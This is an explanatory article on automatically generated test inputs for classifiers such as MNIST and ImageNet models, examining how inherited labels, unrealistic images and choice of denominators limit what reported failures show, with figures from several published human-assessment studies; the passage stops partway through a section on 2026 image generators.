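# Generated tests for classifiers: how label errors and unrealistic inputs limit what failures show

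## What a generated test is and what its failure is meant to show

A classifier is a trained program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A standard example is a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a small greyscale image of one digit, its possible labels are 0 to 9, and developers train it on images that people have already labelled. MNIST, the best-known collection of such images, holds 70,000 of them, each 28 by 28 pixels. Other classifiers sort photographs by the object they show, or messages into spam and legitimate mail.

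Developers set aside part of the labelled data before training and use it only for testing. The classifier's error rate on this held-out test set is an estimate of its error rate on new inputs of the same kind. Researchers use the term generalisation for good performance on inputs that were not used in training. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test data are independent of the classifier, they are independent random draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. By test-set error, digit reading is nearly solved, since current methods label about 99.87% of MNIST's test images correctly.

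The estimate holds only for the source of the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Existing classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. A deployed classifier may meet inputs that differ far more from its training data than these photographs did. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that collecting a large labelled sample of such inputs for testing is often too expensive or impossible. A test generator is a program that makes new inputs instead, usually by searching for ones that the classifier gets wrong.

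### Test cases and the oracle problem

In ordinary software testing, a test case consists of an input and the output a correct program would give for it. For a square root function, the input 9 has the expected output 3, which a tester can confirm by squaring it. For a classifier, the expected output is a label, which has to come from some source that testers call an oracle.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) defines a test failure formally. Let O(x) be the correct label of an input x and f(x) the label that the classifier outputs. The test fails if f(x) ≠ O(x). Checking this is difficult because nobody has a program that computes O, which is known as the oracle problem. If such a program existed, developers would use it instead of training f to approximate it. People can provide the correct labels, but paying them to label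 every generated input is usually too expensive.

Most generators therefore start from a seed, which is an input with a known label, then change it and assume that the label still applies. This assumed label is the expected label, e(x). The test procedure by itself can check only whether f(x) differs from e(x). If they differ, the test is a reported failure, but it is a true failure only if f(x) also differs from O(x).

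Suppose the seed shows a 5 and the generator stops at an image the classifier labels 6. If people still read a 5, the classifier has made a mistake. If people read a 6, the classifier was right and the reported failure is a false alarm. If they read an 8, the failure is real, although the expected label of 5 was also wrong. The test can also miss an error. If the generator has turned the 5 into a 6 and the classifier still outputs 5, the test passes even though the classifier is wrong.

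A search for changed outputs can thus succeed either by making the classifier wrong or by turning the image into a different digit, and comparing f(x) with e(x) does not show which happened.

### Three families of generator

Riccio and Tonella group generators by what they alter. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) use much the same grouping in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*.

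Some generators change the raw input, altering pixel values in images or replacing words or letters in text. DeepXplore brightens or darkens a seed image, or covers part of it with a small patch, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. The results stay close to the seeds, so large regions of possible input remain untested.

A second approach uses a generative model, a program trained to produce new images that resemble its training data. The model builds each image from a list of numbers called the latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is its latent space. In one model for MNIST, the vector has 100 entries, while the image has 784 pixels. A small step in latent space can change the slant of a digit or the shape of a stroke, which would otherwise take coordinated changes to many pixels. The tool Sinvad adds a random amount to one entry of the vector and uses the model to generate an image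 from the result. The images can lie far from anything in the original data, and their quality depends on the generative model.

Other generators edit an explicit description of the object. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, in which a few control points set the path of each stroke. It moves the control points and converts the drawing back into pixels. This method works where a good description exists. Riccio and Tonella used the method for digits but found no suitable description for the varied photographs of ImageNet.

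Every generator needs a measure of which alterations bring it closer to a failure. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a typical score: the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the expected label is "5" and the classifier gives 0.90 to "5" and 0.06 to the next highest label, "6", the score is 0.84. Their program worked on 25 latent vectors at a time, kept those with the lowest scores, combined and altered them at random, and repeated this up to 250 times. It stopped as soon as a score fell below zero, which meant the classifier had switched to another label.

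### Valid, label-preserving, realistic, representative

Three properties help determine whether an image from such a search is a good test. The image is valid if people can confidently place it in one of the task's classes, label-preserving if its correct label is still that of the seed, and realistic if it looks like something the real source would produce. The table applies these terms to images that a generator might make from one seed, a handwritten 5.

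| What the generator did to the 5 | Valid | Label-preserving | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened the strokes, as a softer pen would | yes | yes | yes |
| Put grey speckle on the background, which is plain black throughout MNIST | yes | yes | no |
| Closed the lower curve into a loop, so that people read a 6 | yes | no | yes |
| Scribbled over the digit, as a writer does to cancel it | no | no | yes |
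| Broke the strokes into scattered dots | no | no | no |

An invalid image cannot preserve its label, because an image that nobody can place in a class has no correct label. All other combinations of validity and label preservation are possible. Classifiers add to the problem because they return a label for any input of the right dimensions. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will output some animal, as Riccio and Tonella note.

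Representativeness is a property of a set of tests, not of a single image. A test set is representative if each kind of input occurs in it in the same proportion as in deployment. Riccio and Tonella started every digit test from a 5 to limit the resources their experiments needed. A hundred such images could all pass for real handwriting, but the set would still be a poor sample of the digits on bank cheques, for example. A representative set can also need unrealistic-looking images. If a scanner sometimes smears the page, the set has to include some images that nobody can read.

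Researchers use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Merabishvili and colleagues describe valid inputs as both plausible and recognisable, which makes some realism part of validity. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers some studies that reported the average size of the alteration as evidence of validity. Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism. For example, a heavily edited picture of a dog may look wholly unnatural and still be recognisable as an animal.

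### What a set of failures may be used to claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic of any test score as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. The same list of failures can therefore support one claim well and another poorly.

The most modest claim is that the classifier errs on some recognisable input. A single failure proves this if the image is valid and its correct label differs from the classifier's output. The image need not look natural, and if a person has checked it, it does not matter how often the generator gets the labels of other images wrong. The claim is rather weak, because any classifier with less than perfect accuracy already errs on some held-out image. A new failure is therefore interesting only for the kind of image it involves.

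A tester may want to go further and claim that the classifier relies on a particular wrong feature. Dunn and colleagues tested whether generated failures could support this claim by planting eight such faults themselves. For one fault, they trained a classifier on pictures of palaces and castles, labelled "palace" where the sky was clear and "castle" where it was cloudy. They then generated 200 failing tests, half from each class, and compared each mislabelled image with its seed. The sky had become visibly cloudier in 67% of the tests that started from palaces, and visibly clearer in 73% of those that started from castles. The share of tests in which the planted feature visibly changed was as high as 94% for a fault involving colour saturation, but only about 15% for one involving which side of a cup the handle was on.

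The experimenters behind these figures judged the images by eye and knew which feature to look for. They also tested EfficientNet-B4, an accurate ImageNet classifier with no planted fault. They got at least 200 failing tests for every pair of classes but could not trace the failures to any simple feature of this kind. They concluded that the classifier relies on features that people have no concepts for. That may well be right, but it helps a developer repair the classifier much less than knowing that it relies on the sky.

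Researchers also use failures to argue that one generator or classifier is better than another. Maryam and colleagues describe counting the failures each generator finds within a fixed budget as a standard way to rank generators. The ranking is sound only if false alarms and invalid images make up about the same share of each count. In one of their MNIST comparisons, a generator built on a variational autoencoder (a type of generative model) produced 99 reported failures and one built on a generative adversarial network (another type) produced 96, but the second was slightly ahead once human assessors had removed the invalid and mislabelled images. Comparing classifiers A and B on images from a search that kept only A's failures is also misleading, because A scores zero on that set by construction and B will look better regardless of its overall accuracy.

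The hardest claim to support is that the classifier will fail at a given rate in deployment. Generated tests fail to meet two of the three conditions for a held-out estimate. They are not independent of the classifier, because the search uses the classifier's outputs at every step, and they are not drawn at random from the source, because the search derives new inputs from earlier ones. The MNIST classifier in the comparison above had a listed accuracy of 99.46%, yet the search based on the variational autoencoder, with the larger of two step sizes, reported a failure from every one of its 99 usable seeds. That 100% figure measures how reliably the search finds a way to change the output, not how often the classifier would misread digits in deployment.

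### Threats to validity

Experimental researchers call assumptions of this kind threats to validity, meaning ways in which a study's conclusion could be wrong even though the researchers carried out the study as described. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes them as hidden and sometimes untestable assumptions that can invalidate a claim when they are false. "Validity" here refers to a study's conclusion, not to whether people can recognise an image.

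Software engineering researchers commonly distinguish four kinds. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), a study of programming practice, gives short definitions that carry over to generated tests:

- Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the thing it stands for. A count of reported failures stands for a count of classifier errors.
- Internal validity concerns whether the supposed cause produced the observed difference. Riccio and Tonella had to run their generators in two software frameworks, so they copied the same trained weights into both. Otherwise a difference between generators could have been a difference between classifiers.
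- External validity concerns whether the result holds outside the study, for other data or in industrial use.
- Conclusion validity, which König and colleagues call statistical validity, concerns whether the numbers support the inference. Riccio and Tonella generated 20 ImageNet tests per tool, so a single image moves a percentage by at least five points.

Label error mainly threatens construct validity, because the failure count includes false alarms, which are not classifier errors. It also threatens internal validity in a comparison of generators if one makes more labels wrong than another and the extra false alarms are mistaken for a better ability to find faults. Unrepresentative inputs threaten external validity, because the failure rate may differ in deployment even if every failure is real.

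Authors do not always classify these problems the same way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists false labels under internal validity, which it takes to mean the reliability of the measurement. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, treats construct validity as a matter of external validity. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) examined a sample of leading journal articles and found threats of all the other kinds labelled as threats to construct validity.

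## How a generated input gets its expected label

Test generators assign expected labels by rule, before anyone looks at the finished image. Most tools reuse the seed image's label, assuming that the change was too small to alter it or of a kind that wouldn't. Others use the class or prompt given to a generative model. Testers can also compare the outputs of several classifiers, which requires no expected label. Each approach depends on an assumption that some inputs violate.

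### A small change to a seed

Dunn and colleagues state the inheritance rule formally. A perturbation function t takes a seed x and a parameter p, which specifies the change, and returns a new input t(x, p). A similarity constraint d takes the same p and returns true or false. To count as a similarity constraint, d must satisfy the following condition for every input x:

if d(p) is true, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x).

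For pixel changes, p lists the amount added to each pixel value, so t(x, p) = x + p. The constraint d(p) is true if the overall size of p is at most some number ε. The generator only has to find a p for which d(p) is true and the classifier's output for t(x, p) differs from the seed's label. If changes that satisfy d(p) never alter the correct label, any such image is a true failure.

Developers choose the measure of size and the value of ε by hand, and they assume the condition instead of proving it, because a proof would need the correct label of every altered image. The constraint depends only on p, so the same limit applies to every seed, although some seeds are much closer to another class than others. For example, a few altered pixels can completely cover a small, distant object in a photograph. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*,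 Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that moves x into a different class. The limit preserves the labels of all seeds only if it is below the smallest ε\*(x) among them.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change to an image by its ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, or its ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. For ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues give 3 as the usual ℓ2 limit. Tramèr and colleagues show that a change of ℓ2 size 22 can replace a hermit crab in a photograph with a strawberry, and that a change of size 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. Random noise of either size is imperceptible when spread over the whole picture. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white. A distance of 22 is enough to turn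 about 160 pixels from black to white, or to change every value in a patch 50 pixels square by a quarter of its range.

A limit of 3 is well below these two examples, but the usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, 16/255, can be enough to change what an image appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of that size makes a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

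The researchers also tested the assumption on MNIST, where published work on robust classifiers allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, they took an image of a different digit, rotated and shifted it to match the test digit as closely as possible, and blended the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit. This happened for 21% of the images at a limit of 0.3 and for 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, the label changed for 88%. These percentages show that many label changes are possible within the limits, but they do not estimate how often an ordinary test generator causes one, because the researchers were trying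 to change the class.

Even a mathematical proof about a classifier can depend on the inheritance rule. Another group had proved that its classifier would label at least 87% of MNIST's test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, counting the seed's label as correct. On the 100 blended images at that limit, the classifier's output matched the seed's label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only about 60% of the time. The proof was mathematically sound, but it counted an unchanged output as correct even where the digit itself had changed.

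### A change assumed to be harmless

Some large changes to an input do not change its class. Developers have written generators that rotate, shift or zoom an image, alter its brightness or contrast, blur it, or add artificial fog or rain. Text generators replace words with synonyms. In the notation above, p could be an angle of rotation, with d(p) true for every angle up to 20 degrees. The assumption is that changing the property within the permitted range does not affect the class of any seed.

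Rotation breaks this assumption when it turns a 6 into a 9. Limiting the angle prevents this. When Tramèr and colleagues transformed digits for their experiment, they limited rotation to 20 degrees, shifts to 6 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide, shear to 20% and resizing to 50%. They still had people check that the digits had kept their labels, and left out any that had not.

Fog can break the rule in two ways. Fog thin enough to leave a nearby lorry easy to recognise may still hide a distant cyclist completely, which makes the image invalid. And if the classifier sorts road scenes by weather, even light fog changes the correct label from "clear" to "foggy". Whether swapping in a synonym preserves the label also depends on the task. A thesaurus lists "cheap" beside "inexpensive", but calling a hotel's furniture inexpensive is mild praise, while calling it cheap is a complaint. The substitution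 changes the correct label for a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but not for one that sorts them by city.

Dunn and colleagues point out that such operations apply in the same way whatever the image contains. The people who design an operation therefore have to foresee every kind of seed for which it would matter. This uniformity also limits which inputs such tests can produce, since no fixed operation on pixels will, for example, make a dog stick out its tongue.

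### The class or prompt given to a generative model

A conditional generator is a generative model that takes a class label as well as a latent vector. Its developers train it on labelled images so that a request for class y yields a picture of y. Testers can then label the output y without any seed from the original data. This assumes that the output matches the request, which is false if a request for a hen produces a bird with the large comb and long tail feathers of a cock, a separate class in ImageNet. If the model takes a written prompt, the prompt can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the lifting machine called a crane, and the prompt "a photograph of a crane" could produce either.

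*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that generates test images with a diffusion model, a recent type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. HyNeA first generates a starting image from an ImageNet class number. It then trains a small additional network to steer the diffusion model until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class, while keeping the picture close to the starting image. The expected label therefore depends on the assumptions that the starting image shows the requested class and that the later changes preserve it.

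To check that the starting image shows the requested class, Weissl and colleagues test whether the classifier under test recognises that class in it. This removes many bad images, but it relies on the classifier to confirm the label it will later be tested against. Suppose the image generator draws a tiger shark when the request was for a great white shark, and the classifier outputs "great white shark". The image then passes the check with the wrong label. If a slight change makes the classifier output "tiger shark", the test procedure reports a failure even though the classifier is now correct. The check also discards true failures, where the starting image shows the requested class but the classifier gets it wrong.

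For photographs of faces, HyNeA's generator receives no class. The starting labels, such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat", are the classifier's own outputs for the starting image, and HyNeA tries to reverse one of them. The misclassification rate in this study compares the classifier's outputs before and after the change, so by itself it measures only whether the output changed. Weissl and colleagues use a separate study with human evaluators to check whether the class stayed the same.

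### Agreement and disagreement among classifiers

In differential testing, testers look for inputs on which two classifiers for the same task give different outputs. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif et al., 2024) searches the latent space of a generative model for varied images on which two classifiers of similar accuracy disagree. The method needs no expected label because if f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), the two outputs cannot both equal O(x). At least one classifier must be wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

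This reasoning requires the image to have exactly one correct label. If an image shows scattered dots that nobody can read as a digit, one classifier may output 3 and the other 8, but neither answer is correct, so the disagreement doesn't show which classifier reads digits better. Such images are probably common among the results, because the search favors disagreement and accurate classifiers seldom disagree about clear images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that invalid inputs distort the comparison and that people often have to check the inputs.

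Agreement among classifiers can also serve as an oracle. If most classifiers in a group output "castle", the tester takes "castle" as the expected label and reports a failure for any classifier that differs. This assumes that the classifiers do not share their mistakes, but classifiers trained on the same data often do. If every palace in the training data stood under a clear sky, three classifiers might all label a palace under clouds "castle", and the tester would report a failure for a fourth that correctly output "palace".

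Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite a result suggesting that agreement between models can be weak evidence that a label is correct. Other researchers had altered 10,000 MNIST images to mislead a classifier, and the two models compared gave different outputs for only 18 of them. Because the images were meant to cause errors, the models probably agreed on a wrong label for many of the other 9,982.

### Dunn and colleagues' generator step by step

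Dunn and colleagues combine a conditional generator with a limit on the size of the change, which they measure inside the generator instead of in pixels. Their generator is BigGAN, trained on ImageNet. The tester chooses a class y, such as "palace", and draws a random latent vector z. BigGAN then generates the seed image g(z, y), which gets the label y.

BigGAN builds the image in 18 layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The activations of early layers largely determine high-level properties such as the shape and position of objects, while those of later layers determine edges, colours and materials. Dunn and colleagues add a separate amount to each activation in the first six layers and let the remaining layers finish the image without modification. A change to one early activation can therefore alter a whole region of the image in a coordinated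 way. The parameter p is the list of these amounts, and d(p) is true if the ℓ2 norm of p is below ε.

Next the tester chooses a wrong class, such as "castle", and a margin c by which the classifier must prefer it. The search tries to lower the score

L(p) = (highest confidence in any class other than "castle") − (confidence in "castle") + c.

With c = 0.2, a classifier that gives 0.70 to "palace" and 0.10 to "castle" yields a score of 0.80. All the amounts in p start at zero. At each step the program computes the gradient of L, the direction in which a small change to p raises the score fastest, and moves p the opposite way. Once "castle" has risen to 0.62 and "palace" has fallen to 0.30, the score is −0.12 and the search stops. Each image takes 0.8 minutes on average.

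The search could also penalise the size of p, but Dunn and colleagues found this unnecessary. Because p starts at zero and grows slowly, it was still acceptably small when the classifier switched labels. In practice, the change is limited by when the search stops, so a seed that the classifier labels robustly will change more than one it labels with difficulty.

For 1,000 seeds, every altered image was much further from its seed, measured in pixels, than the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits allow. Dunn and colleagues argue that the seed's label can still be correct after such large changes. If a dog moves to another part of a lawn, many pixels change, but the picture still shows a dog.

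### Where the 80% figure comes from

As evidence that generated tests keep the label of their seed, Dunn and colleagues report that people judged this to be true of around 80% of the tests. The figure comes from earlier experiments on four ImageNet classifiers, described in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020). Two of the classifiers had standard training, and two had extra training to resist small pixel changes.

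For each test, the researchers generated an image of a random class and discarded it if the classifier did not output that class. They then searched for a change that would make the classifier output a second random class. This version of the search explicitly limited the size of the change. The limit began at 1, and after each step the program multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1, until the classifier switched.

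Five judges first saw the unaltered image with the name of its intended class. They could answer that it showed that class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. If a majority accepted the image as showing the intended class, the judges who had accepted it answered the same question about the altered version. For each of the four classifiers, over 80% of the accepted images led to an altered version that the classifier got wrong and the judges still placed in the original class.

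Those percentages exclude the seeds that the judges had rejected. In a typical run, the judges rejected about 53 of 192 unaltered images, or 28%, although the classifier had assigned every one to its intended class. They may have rejected some because they didn't know the class names, since ImageNet includes many bird species and dog breeds, though they could open an image search for help. The later paper cites the same experiments as confirmation that BigGAN consistently draws the requested class, which is hard to reconcile with this rejection rate. If people didn't screen the seeds, only about 58% of the tests (0.72 × 0.80) would have both a correct starting label and an unchanged class.

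The judges saw the altered image beside a seed they had just accepted and knew which class to look for, which probably raised the figure of over 80%. They may have recognised a palace that they would not have named unprompted. The figure also comes from a search that spread its changes over all of BigGAN's layers and stopped as soon as the classifier switched. The later method changes only the first six layers, which control the coarsest features, and continues until the classifier scores the wrong class higher by a set margin, so it could well preserve a smaller share of labels.

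The formal definition of a similarity constraint requires the label to stay the same for every input, so a constraint that fails for one test in five doesn't qualify and is only a rule of thumb.

### Reach and certainty of the label

A tester can lower that error rate by tightening the limit, though Dunn and colleagues say this takes more computation per test. It also reduces the variety of the tests. With a limit of ε on each pixel, a test can show only that the classifier reacts to changes of ε or less. Such tests would miss a classifier that relies on the sky to recognise palaces, because turning a clear sky cloudy changes many pixels by far more than ε. A loose limit allows changes of shape, position and background, but also changes that turn a palace into a castle.

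One version of the earlier experiments replaces the human judges with a fixed upper limit on the size of the change. Lowering the limit leaves fewer images whose class has changed, but also excludes many whose class has not. Dunn and colleagues conclude that a tester can avoid label errors completely only by having people label the images or by using changes that could never alter the class, which they consider very limiting.

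The handwritten 5 shows why no single limit works well. Thickening its strokes preserves the label but changes pixels along the whole digit, while closing its lower curve to make a 6 changes only a few. Any pixel limit loose enough to admit the thick 5 therefore also admits the 6. A better measure of distance would put the thick 5 closer to the seed than the 6 is, and limits on a generator's activations are an attempt at such a measure.

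Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image of the seed's class is closer to the seed than any image of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to label every other image correctly, because each image would be closest to the example of its own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels. A tester who lacks a perfect classifier therefore cannot expect a limit that admits every label-preserving change and no others, though some very small limit may still be safe for every seed.

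Dunn and colleagues prioritized reach because they considered 80% high enough to reveal faults in the classifiers they tested. That is reasonable when someone inspects the images for a pattern, since a recurring pattern can still be visible when a minority of the labels are wrong.

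## How often generated inputs keep their label

In published measurements, between 9% and 100% of valid generated tests keep their seed's label, depending on the generator, the dataset and the seed's class. Dunn and colleagues reported 80% for one generator on ImageNet. Later studies compared several generators and found much lower rates on small images of digits.

Two of these studies check generated images in two stages. The validity rate is the share of generated images that people can place in one of the task's classes. The label-preservation rate is the share of valid images that people place in the seed's class. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of tests that pass both checks. If 90% of a generator's images are valid and 9% of the valid ones keep their label, about 8 tests in 100 pass.

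### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on classifiers for the MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) datasets. SVHN contains 600,000 small colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, DeepJanus edits vector drawings of digits, and Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (the generator by Dunn and colleagues) work inside a generative model.

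Each tool ran until it had reported 100 failures for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which ran only on the digit datasets. The researchers then hired 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had two of them label each generated image. For the digit datasets, the assessors chose a digit from 0 to 9 or answered that the image showed none. An image counted as valid if both assessors assigned it a class and as invalid if neither did. If only one did, the researchers discarded the image.

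In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
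| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

On MNIST, people could read almost every image from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, but more than 40% of those images no longer showed a 5. Results were worse on SVHN, where the label-preservation rate averaged only 38%. The clearest example is Sinvad's set of 100 house numbers. Assessors agreed on whether 74 of them were valid and accepted 67 as digits, but only about 6 of the 67 still showed a 5, and most showed other digits.

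The five tools produced 500 SVHN tests. The assessors agreed on whether 366 of them were valid, accepted 296 of those, and placed about 114 in the seed's class. They therefore confirmed the expected label for roughly 23% of the reported failures. Even if all 134 disputed images had kept their label, the share would be just under half.

An image that has changed class can still be a true failure if the classifier's output matches neither the old class nor the new one. Riccio and Tonella count only label-preserving images as true misclassifications, so their rates somewhat understate how often the classifier was wrong on valid images.

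They suggest that Sinvad did badly because it does not limit the values inside the generative model, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps them within the range observed during training. This fits the SVHN results, where Feature Perturbations preserved 46% of labels and Sinvad 9%, but not the MNIST results, where the two tools did about equally badly. Such limits may help keep an image readable without keeping it in the same class.

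DeepJanus preserved 93% of labels on MNIST but only 9% on SVHN. Its vector format suits pale strokes on a black background, but it reduces a photograph of a house number to black-and-white contours. DLFuzz preserved 50% of labels on SVHN, which is harder to explain because it preserved at least 95% on the other two datasets and adds only faint noise, which is unlikely to turn one digit into another. SVHN images are blurry and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may have disagreed with the dataset's labels before DLFuzz changed anything. The surveys contained only generated images and one easy control question, so we can't tell how often people would have disagreed with the labels of the original photographs.

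### How far these rates generalise

All the digit tests started from a 5 and all the ImageNet tests from a pizza. A 5 is close in shape to a 6, and it may be harder for a search to turn a 0, for example, into another readable digit. Few of ImageNet's thousand classes resemble pizza.

The ImageNet survey probably made its labels look more reliable than they were, because assessors saw the expected class among their options. A distorted pizza is easier to recognise when "pizza" is one of the choices. The other options were the class that the classifier had output, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

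The ImageNet samples were also small. Sinvad's 83% is 5 images out of 6, because the assessors disagreed about half of its 20 images and rejected 4 of the rest. Feature Perturbations kept the label in all 20 of its images, but a generator with a true rate of 86% would do so about one time in twenty. Its true rate may therefore not be much higher than the 80% that Dunn and colleagues gave.

Discarding the disputed images probably raised the rates as well. On SVHN, the assessors disagreed about 24% to 32% of each tool's images. These were presumably harder to read than the rest, and a tester who runs the generator without assessors gets them too.

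### Three generative models under one search

The five tools differ in both how they search and how they make images, so comparing them cannot establish which of the two causes the lost labels. Maryam and colleagues held the search constant by combining the population search described earlier with three kinds of image generator in turn. These were a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they trained further for each task.

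The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy bear. For each task and model, the researchers made 100 seeds and kept those that the classifier labelled as expected. They recruited 364 assessors and again assigned two to each image. For ImageNet, the assessors chose from the expected class, eight common wrong outputs and two "other" answers, which made the question less leading than a choice of four.

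When the diffusion model was used on SVHN with the larger of two step sizes, 95 of the 100 seeds were usable, and the search reported a failure from every one of the 95. The assessors judged 22 of those 95 images valid and saw the expected digit in 4 of the 22, so 4 of the 95 reported failures passed both checks.

| Model and step size (SVHN) | Reported failures | Judged valid | Label-preserving |
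|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, smaller | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Diffusion, larger | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| GAN, smaller | 36 | 11 | 5 |
| GAN, larger | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| VAE, smaller | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| VAE, larger | 66 | 26 | 8 |

With the larger step, the diffusion model has the most reported failures, followed by the GAN with 83 and the VAE with 66. The GAN has the most label-preserving failures, with 15, followed by the VAE with 8 and the diffusion model with 4. A tester who chose a generator by its reported failures would therefore have picked the one with the fewest label-preserving failures. The difference between 8 and 4 could be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 4 probably is not.

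The ranking does not reverse on CIFAR-10. With the same step size, the diffusion model produces more reported failures than the GAN (87 against 69) and more label-preserving ones (37 against 5). (The paper reports an advantage of up to 32 times for the diffusion model here, but the label-preserving counts give about seven.) Maryam and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are worth the extra computation for varied photographs but not for simple digits. They suggest that digit images have too little detail for the diffusion process to exploit.

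Some of the lost labels may have been wrong before the search began. The VAE encodes a real image from the test set, so the expected label comes from the dataset. The diffusion model starts from a written prompt, and if it draws a 3 from a prompt for an 8, the expected label is already wrong. Keeping only seeds for which the classifier agrees with the prompt removes many of these errors, but not all. Since the assessors labelled only the final images, their answers don't show whether an error came from the seed or the search.

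How often images keep their label also depends strongly on the class of the seed. With the larger step, 86% of the diffusion model's valid pizza images kept their label, but only 56% of its valid teddy bear images did. The classifier and the search were the same for both, but the researchers had trained a separate version of the diffusion model for each class. Given this gap, the high ImageNet rates for pizza in the earlier comparison can't be assumed to be typical of ImageNet.

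Across all five tasks, three models and both step sizes, the searches reported 1,819 failures, of which 634 (35%) were valid and label-preserving. This percentage depends on the mix of tasks, because the rate varied from 14% for SVHN to 64% for pizza.

### What the validity percentages leave out

The validity percentages in the two comparisons have different denominators. Riccio and Tonella divide the number of valid images by the number on which the assessors agreed. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded disputed images, but in their published percentages they divide by all reported failures. For the diffusion model on SVHN, they give 23.16%, which is 22 divided by 95. Disputed images therefore seem to lower the percentage as much as rejected ones do.

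The choice of denominator could change the validity rate considerably. Suppose the assessors disagreed about 27% of the 95 images, the average share for SVHN in the earlier study. About 26 images would then be disputed, and the validity rate among the remaining 69 would be 32%. Either denominator is acceptable, depending on whether a disputed image is treated as missing or as a bad test. But because the two studies use different denominators, comparing their validity rates doesn't show which set of generators produces more readable images. The label-preservation rates are easier to compare, because both studies divide by valid images.

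### Larger steps

In each round of the search, the program added random noise, scaled by a step size, to the latent vector. Maryam and colleagues set the smaller step size to 1/10,000 of the range of values in each model's latent vectors and the larger to 1/1,000. If a round brought no improvement, the program doubled the step size for the next one.

On SVHN, the larger step raised the diffusion model's reported failures from 66 to 95 but cut its label-preserving failures from 15 to 4. Across the three models, reported failures rose from 135 to 244, while label-preserving failures stayed at 27. The whole increase came from images that failed one of the two checks or that the assessors disagreed about.

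CIFAR-10 is a counterexample, because the larger step raised the diffusion model's reported failures from 78 to 87 and the number that kept their label from 29 to 37. On MNIST, the VAE found only 4 reported failures with the smaller step, and 2 of them kept their label. With the larger step it found 99, and 36 kept their label. A smaller proportion kept their label with the larger step, but the increase in their number makes it worthwhile if people are going to check the images anyway.

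Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation across all the models. Their counts mostly support this. With larger steps, the share of reported failures that passed both checks fell in eight of the fifteen combinations of task and model, rose in five and stayed the same in two. In their conclusion they write that larger steps speed up the search without compromising either property, which is too strong given the diffusion model's results on SVHN. A tester cannot predict whether a larger step will raise or lower the share that passes, so the labels need checking again whenever the step size changes.

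### Image generators from 2026

Merabishvili and colleagues tried to improve the images by keeping the search close to typical examples. Their generator is StyleGAN2, a type of GAN that converts each latent vector into a second vector, w, before drawing the image. A technique called truncation moves w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

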